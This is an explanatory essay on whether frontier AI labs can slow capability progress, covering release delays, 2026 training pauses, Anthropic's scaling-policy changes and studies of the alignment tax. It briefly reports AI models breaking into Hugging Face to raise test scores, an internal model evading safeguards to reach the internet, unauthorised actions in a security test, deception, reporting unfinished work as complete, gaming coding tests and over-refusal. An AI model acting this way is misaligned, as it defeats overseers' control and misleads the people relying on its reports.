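In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions that year, and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

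Others matched GPT-2 in six months. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nine days earlier, Nvidia had announced a similar model more than five times as large, so Nvidia had already surpassed GPT-2 in size while OpenAI was still holding it back.

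For a while, other groups followed OpenAI in holding back GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of the model that summer and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. (His copy turned out to be weaker than the original.) OpenAI reported on August 20 that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Two days later Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, which made a full-size version public even though several other groups had held back.

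All these groups had OpenAI's paper, which described how GPT-2 worked. The case is good evidence that a lab can't keep a model to itself for long after explaining how to build it, but much weaker evidence that others would have built GPT-2 by August 2019 if OpenAI never had.

### History: the first Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it didn't want to speed up AI progress and was wary of demonstrating new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

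Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did not reduce the capability of the most advanced models. OpenAI had a comparable product on the market within about eight months, and it didn't need to copy Claude. It had finished training GPT-4, which was much stronger than the first ChatGPT, in August 2022.

Holding Claude back may have delayed the race to sell chatbots, however. ChatGPT's success led Google and Microsoft to rush out chatbots and brought a lot of investment into the field. If Claude had come out in the summer of 2022 and become equally popular, that rush might have started several months earlier. Nobody can know whether it would have, because Anthropic was small and little known. But a release delay can slow later progress in this way even though it doesn't change the current frontier.

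### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but restricted access to it so that maintainers of critical software could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on April 23, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute found the two models comparable in its hacking tests. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before the Mythos announcement, so it can't have matched Mythos by copying it. This makes the Mythos case better evidence than the GPT-2 case that the leading labs are close and could replace one another, at least in this skill.

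The delay still had some value. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so attackers could not use all its abilities as soon as it went on sale, and the defenders kept part of their head start. But Anthropic kept training models throughout the delay and released its next public flagship, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, so the Mythos case can't show what happens when a lab stops doing capability research.

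### GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. According to The Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more than earlier models had and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. (Customers don't want those faults either, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.)

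OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. On October 23, GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's best public model. By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon in October. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the index.

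Customers therefore waited at most two months, and OpenAI soon recovered most of the ground it lost in the rankings. Its research continued in the meantime, and it announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. The delay kept one faulty model off the market but does not seem to have produced a clearly safer one, since by OpenAI's own account GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

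### Short pauses in training

The closest any leading lab has come to a capability pause is a few short, partial stops in the second half of 2026.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused training in August. Anthropic then revealed its own pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of the incidents behind that pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the most recent delay and an OpenAI delay that it dated to September.

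| Lab | When | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Some frontier training | Two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Training of its most powerful models | Not stated | An internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet |
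| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work, with no incident |

OpenAI's September delay may be the August pause under a later date, since the two descriptions are very similar.

These pauses are too short to show up in public measurements. Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about half a point every two weeks, or about 1.6 points every six weeks, which is far less than the error range for a single model. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its August pause, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

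The two summer pauses came close together, but each company had its own incident to deal with and didn't need the other's example to pause. Some people in the industry credited the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter for the pauses. Nolan writes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. That is a little evidence against premise 3, though only for pauses of a few weeks.

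It also helped that the pauses came when OpenAI was short of compute. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September. It therefore had a ready use for any chips left idle by the pauses.

Anthropic's winter delay is the first of these cases that the company described as a precaution. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors can tolerate a short delay, but one day's trading can't show how they would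 react to a year without a new model.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Four such models in a year would mean eight weeks of waiting, but researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait, so Anthropic's progress would be delayed by much less than eight weeks.

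OpenAI did not announce a matching delay that day. It published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. But the essay also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan in September that companies needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

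### The promise to pause

From 2023 to early 2026, Anthropic had a standing promise that went further than any of these pauses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required matching sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models that reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

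Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals' conduct. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

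Anthropic never had to pause under the policy. In May 2025, it put into effect the third level of safeguards (ASL-3), which include software that detects and blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it did this alone and at a reasonable cost.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the policy within months, according to Anthropic (2026), and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. A lab can therefore influence its rivals by going first. But publishing a framework is easy, and none of those companies had to stop training to do it.

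### Why Anthropic dropped it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The main reason it gave there was that one developer pausing alone could let those with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but it wanted to prepare for it. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

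The company gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
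- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would push other companies and governments to act, and this mostly did not happen.
- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers and considers it "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add an argument from a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, and could have made it less honest about danger.

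These reasons don't all support the same change. If the tests are ambiguous, a lab could pause whenever it can't rule out danger, and Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards to its models in that situation. The impossibility of perfect security suggests that a pause would last a long time, but not that it would achieve nothing. Only the argument about competitors implies that a pause would fail, and Anthropic supported that argument with reasoning about what rivals would do, since nobody had tried a pause.

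### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. An appendix contains the company's commitments related to competitors, which are summarised here.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
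| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay development and release until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

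The first commitment applies where premise 1 is false and lasts only as long as the lead, while the second applies where rivals are already careful. Neither covers the situation that worries people most, a close race against rivals whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It added those words in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, and said at the time that it had always been free to pause.

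"Highly capable" refers to AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. Either of two tests is enough to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified in the July revision that AI's contribution alone isn't enough. If progress were steady or slowing, the second test would not be met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

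Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the threshold by July 15, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

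If Anthropic meets the threshold, it must work on ambitious security projects, keep detailed records of its AI development, have AI search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, assess its models' alignment, and publish reports for outside review. A delay is required only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a similar model. Anthropic could hardly claim to have that evidence, because OpenAI is near it on most public measures.

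Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run anyway, about three weeks later. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company now slows down at its own discretion, which lets it respond to unforeseen problems but gives rivals and the public less to rely on than a rule would.

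### Rivals' conduct in other companies' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

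Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, saying that they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It did not set out a procedure like OpenAI's for deciding when rivals had fallen short.

OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's before 2026, starts from full safeguards and lets the company lower them if a rival is reckless. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from the safeguards it thinks it can manage alone and promises more only if its rivals are careful or far behind. Under the old arrangement, a company that couldn't tell what its rivals were doing had to keep its stronger safeguards, but under the new one it can keep the weaker ones.

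If every company adopts a clause that makes its caution depend on the others' caution, the labs are in something like a stag hunt, and premise 3 can become true simply because each lab believes it.

### How people judged the change

Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first and then became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it would no longer damage its reputation by breaking a promise to pause. A real pause would also have been a credible signal of danger. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

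They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They value the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

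Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it might become expensive. When the Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", it cited the February decision.

The dates support the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the two thresholds with one based on the higher and removed the pause commitment. Less than nine months after that, it declared that the new threshold had been met.

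Under version 2.2, once it reached the higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to make its security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model, pause, or use its exception for rivals' conduct. It might also have argued that it had not reached the old threshold, which concerned what a particular model could do, since it does not consider Mythos 5.2 on its own to have met even the new one. So Anthropic might not have had to pause in November under the old promise, but it would have had to explain publicly why it wasn't pausing.

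The critics' account and the company's are more similar than they seem. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not meet the higher requirements alone, which amounts to saying that the promise had become too burdensome to keep. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary promise to pause is unlikely to survive in a close race. It doesn't show what a pause would have achieved, because Anthropic changed the promise before it had to pause. Whether the company was right to stay in the race is a separate moral question.

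### Facial recognition in 2020

Three large technology companies came closer to a real withdrawal in facial recognition, a field outside frontier AI. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, they all limited that business within four days. IBM announced on June 8 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft, which said it was not selling the technology to American police departments, promised not to start until a national law governed its use.

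Specialist vendors such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling to police. In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 24 federal agencies and found that 18 had used facial recognition in the previous fiscal year and that 10 planned to expand their use by 2023. Congress did not pass the national law that Microsoft wanted. In 2023, IBM itself signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that includes facial recognition, though the company said this was not the general-purpose kind it had given up.

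The three companies acted together, but the protests pressured all of them at once, so it is unclear how much IBM's decision influenced the other two. Police could keep using the technology because other vendors already had working products, whereas a rival to a leading AI lab would still have to build the next model. Withdrawing also cost the three companies little because facial recognition was a tiny part of each one's business, while frontier models bring in most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

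## Whether safety work also speeds up capability progress

Moving researchers and chips from capability research to safety work slows a lab less if the safety work also makes its models more capable. Some safety work does, so people often argue that a careful lab need not fall behind. The evidence supports this argument for some kinds of safety work, such as training models to follow instructions, and contradicts it for others, such as removing knowledge of weapons. When safety work does improve capabilities, caution slows the lab less, but it also does less to slow the field.

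### How safety work can make models more capable

The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022. GPT-3, the company's language model from 2020, had only learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI changed this in three steps. First, people wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model to give answers that the second model rated highly. Safety researchers had helped develop this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make AI systems do what people want.

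People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race at the end of 2022.

InstructGPT made GPT-3 far more useful, mostly by making its existing abilities easier to use. Scores on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, fell at first, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

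Safety work can also make models more reliable, which matters most in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

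Halving a model's error rate doubles the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. If a doubling in task length still corresponds to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, halving the error rate could improve capabilities about as much as four months of ordinary progress.

Safety work accounts for only part of that gain, however. Many errors in long tasks come from a lack of skill, which capability researchers already work on. Safety work helps when the fault is in the model's behaviour, such as reporting unfinished work as complete. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of faults like this. Real agents can also detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula overstates the difficulty of long tasks.

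Finding models that game their training tests also avoids wasted effort. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that, while being trained to write better code, had learned to end the program before all the tests ran and still receive credit. They caught it by having another model read its written reasoning. A lab that finds such a trick early can fix the test instead of spending more compute teaching the model to cheat. But stopping the cheating can lower a model's scores even as it makes the model more useful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, did so to score higher on a test.

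Trust in a model can speed up progress indirectly. Customers give more work to a model they trust with their files and money, and a regulator is more likely to allow a model whose safeguards work reliably. Wider use brings in revenue, which pays for more compute. A lab that trusts its models to work unattended can also use them for more of its own research. These benefits take longer than a higher test score, and they depend on customers being able to tell which models are safe.

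### How closely safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models score better on safety tests. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

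| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
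| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed capability. Ren and colleagues worry that companies can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". The result can depend on the measure chosen. One measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it also penalises wrong answers.

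The counterargument holds only if safety work raises capability, and these correlations don't show that it does. They are at least as consistent with capability raising safety scores, since training compute predicted ETHICS scores almost as well as capability did. Training on human preferences may be the exception. People tend to prefer more competent answers, so a lab that trains a model to give preferred answers is partly doing capability research.

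Newer studies mostly find weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality as rated by users. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, compared models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 points on capability and at most 0.11 on avoiding harm.

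Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between task success and results on any of the three safety tests they checked. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether safer models are also more useful, but its sample was so small that it could have missed all but a strong relationship.

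Small samples can also produce false correlations. With only seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). On one of those tests, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A lab's safety score may therefore be a poor measure of how safe its models are, whether or not it correlates with capability.

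### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Researchers usually measure only the lost capability. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the tax on a model's reasoning in this way:

tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and describes an experiment in which the training that made a reasoning model safest also reduced its general ability the most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, disagrees, arguing that the loss depends on the training and testing methods, so researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall.

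Recent measurements support the second view. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied one alignment method to two small models. Both became more truthful, gaining about five to seven points on TruthfulQA. One model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82 to 66, while the other's fell by only about two points.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Developers often train a model on safe answers written by a different model, and learning to imitate an unfamiliar style may disrupt its reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the examples in the model's own style, the model was just as safe, and its average reasoning accuracy was 30% higher with one set of safety data and 21% higher with another than after training on the original examples. Reasoning accuracy also fell more when the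 style of the examples differed more from the model's.

Safety training sometimes makes a model refuse more questions without making its answers worse. In a study of 26 models' cultural knowledge, *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that aligned models refused more of the sensitive questions but answered the rest no less accurately. Customers who need answers to the refused questions still go without them. A model's size did not predict how much it lost through safety training, so larger models don't seem to avoid the loss automatically.

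Safety work can also begin in pretraining, before the usual alignment training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to the pretraining data, which made the models better aligned and only marginally affected their general capabilities.

These studies mostly used open models much smaller than the leading ones, and frontier labs rarely publish scores from before and after safety training. The labs have more staff and compute for finding safety methods that preserve capability, so their capability tax may be lower. But even if a model loses no capability, testing, monitoring and waiting still take time and money, which the capability tax leaves out.

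Some safety work brings no capability gain, because its purpose is to limit what a model will do or what people can do with it. Removing knowledge of biological weapons makes a model worse at biology questions that legitimate researchers may also ask. Protecting a model from theft takes up engineers' time and adds steps to everyone else's work. Training a model to resist jailbreaks doesn't make it better at legitimate tasks, though it can let the company sell a model that it might otherwise have to withhold.

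Progress on these problems doesn't come automatically with larger models either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements in capability would predict. This is encouraging for safety researchers, but it also means that someone has to do the safety work, and that a lab gains less capability from it.

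### What a lab loses by doing more safety work

In Gan's model, three racing labs each use 50% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Suppose one lab doubles the share of its compute used for safety to 10% and takes all the extra from capability research, which falls from 50% to 45%. The lab would finish about 18 days late under the model's formula for arrival dates. There is no delay if the added safety work makes its capability research 5% more productive, which seems possible if that work includes catching flawed training tests.

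If the lab raises safety to 25% and cuts capability research to 30%, it finishes three months late. To finish on time, it would need the safety work to make capability research 29% more productive. A gain that large is hard to believe when the safety work includes security and jailbreak resistance. A modest shift towards safety may therefore barely delay a lab, but a large one still puts it behind.

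A lab can also take compute for safety work from its customers, which leaves its capability research at full speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan, studies a regulator that decides how one lab should divide its compute. In the main calculation, customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. If the lab uses the freed compute for safety, with relatively more of it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version. Early work helps more because its results protect every later model. If the regulator can also cut capability research, the risk falls by less than one further percentage point.

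Whether compute for safety work should come from customer service or capability research depends on what happens to the research compute once the takeoff period ends. If it can serve customers immediately, they lose a lot from any delay, so they lose less by giving up some service now. If it can't, they lose little from delay, and capability research should also contribute. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers when research uses more than 64% of the compute. Gan finds from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers.

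The paper measures customers' loss of services but not the lab's loss of revenue. For a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, serving fewer customers could slow later research just as cutting the research budget would.

The AI Futures Project's estimates also suggest that some precautions would cause little delay. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The project thinks its model slightly underestimates this delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones would cause longer delays if the company maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress: about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four for automation of nearly all white-collar work.

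Anthropic can reassure its investors with numbers like these. But a postponement that sets the company back two or three days hardly slows progress at the frontier, so most of its value has to come from what the staff do with the six weeks.

### When a safety method helps everyone

Safety work that makes one lab faster can make the whole field faster if other labs copy it. The clearest example is InstructGPT, whose method became standard across the industry. Chatbots trained with it attracted the money that paid for much larger models. Models became more useful and better behaved, but development did not slow down.

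Amodei counts on this kind of copying, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *Alignment Pretraining* explains that methods are likely to spread if they are easy to add to existing training and reduce capability only slightly. A method that also improves the product should spread fastest, since a company would want it even if it didn't care about safety. Such methods therefore do the least to slow companies down, while burdensome measures such as strict security may spread only if a regulator requires them.

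Copying also shortens the delay when a leader stops. Suppose again that a leader is three months ahead and stops for good 12 months before it would have reached a target. If it has published a safety method that makes the second lab 5% faster, the delay falls from 3 months to 2.3. No one has measured how much a typical safety method speeds up rivals.

Faster progress doesn't have to mean more danger. A method that speeds up the field by 5% and halves the number of serious faults at each level of capability could be worth having. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend judging safety research by whether it improves safety more than capability, and reporting how strongly scores on each new safety test correlate with capability. Human preference training does badly by this standard, and better resistance to jailbreaks does well.

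The overlap also makes promises about safety spending hard to check. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. A company could meet part of such a pledge by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Gan's allocation paper finds that a regulator loses little by setting fixed compute shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety research also advances capability. If it does, the regulator needs to know by how much, because the loss under each rule depends on it.

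### Whether rivals use added safety to go faster

Labs might respond to safer models by speeding up, much as some drivers go faster on a better road. Gan tests this by giving all three racing labs better safety research and letting them choose their speed again. In some cases each lab spends more compute on safety, and in others each month of safety research produces more knowledge. The second column shows the risk if the labs don't react, and the last two show what they do and the risk that results. (The two figures marked "about" are calculations from Gan's equations.)

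| Change in safety research at every lab | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research share that labs choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 10% | about 65% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 25% | about 46% | 75% | 54% |
| 25% more productive | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% more productive | 51% | 78% | 59% |
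| Twice as productive | 32% | 95% | 44% |
| 25% less productive | 86% | 95% | 89% |

In this model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk by 12 percentage points if no lab changed speed. But the labs speed up, which cancels three points of that reduction. Across the three cases with more productive research, speeding up cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so better safety research still makes everyone safer.

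Once safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of waiting removes less, so the labs speed up. In the last row, they also speed up when safety research gets worse, because a month of waiting then achieves too little to be worth it. Gan's starting point happens to be close to the productivity of safety research at which racing labs have the most reason to wait, so a change in either direction makes them go faster.

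The result depends partly on the model's unrealistic assumption that labs earn nothing from customers before the race ends. The labs are therefore willing to spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on capability research, leaving none for customers. A real company would need revenue from customers and couldn't speed up as much, so Gan probably overstates how much of the safety gain labs would lose by moving compute into capability research.

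### Why another model favours restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress strengthens the incentive to pace (keep to the safety threshold), because firms that pace give up less growth. It also weakens that incentive by making racing less dangerous, since racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Under the paper's assumptions about how danger grows, the second effect never outweighs the first, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain.

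But firms still race, even if safety progresses almost as fast as they can. The table gives an example from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, in which the danger is κ times the leading firm's distance above the threshold. It uses the same profit numbers as the earlier example (α = 2 and β = 1) and a discount rate of 3.

| How quickly danger grows | Safety moves at half the firms' top speed | Safety moves almost at the firms' top speed |
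|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | Only racing | Only racing |
| κ = 2.5 | Only racing | Either racing or pacing |
| κ = 5 | Either racing or pacing | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When danger grows slowly (κ = 1), firms race no matter how good safety research becomes. If safety research advances nearly as fast as they do, racing gains them very little over pacing, but it also puts them in very little danger, and the gain still exceeds the loss. In the middle case, faster safety progress makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each firm still races if it expects the other to.

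The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stays at the threshold faces no risk, so it can choose a safe speed. In Gan's, every level of capability carries some risk, which safety knowledge can reduce but not eliminate. Better safety research in that model makes the race less dangerous, but labs still have no safe alternative to it.

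Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race, whereas labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and can't change it in response to rivals.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because "pacing" in Fudenberg and Koh's model means advancing capability as fast as safety allows. If safety research speeds up from 50% to 90% of the firms' top speed, firms that pace speed up by the same amount. In both papers, labs use some of the progress in safety to advance capability faster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do this without added danger as long as they stay at the threshold, while Gan's labs accept more danger than they need to.

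Gan's assumption about danger seems closer to the labs' position in 2026. Anthropic found that its own tests couldn't always show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, so a lab can't just stop at a level that everyone knows is safe. But Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in that firms can watch each other and change course. Both models leave out a lab's choice of how much safety work to do and any direct improvement in capability from that work, so neither can be used to test the counterargument.

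### How much good work can reduce the risk

The value of a short slowdown depends on how much safer a lab can make its models in the time it gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends heavily on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

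Amodei wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that the labs also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. He thinks careful work and a moderate slowdown together can be sufficient.

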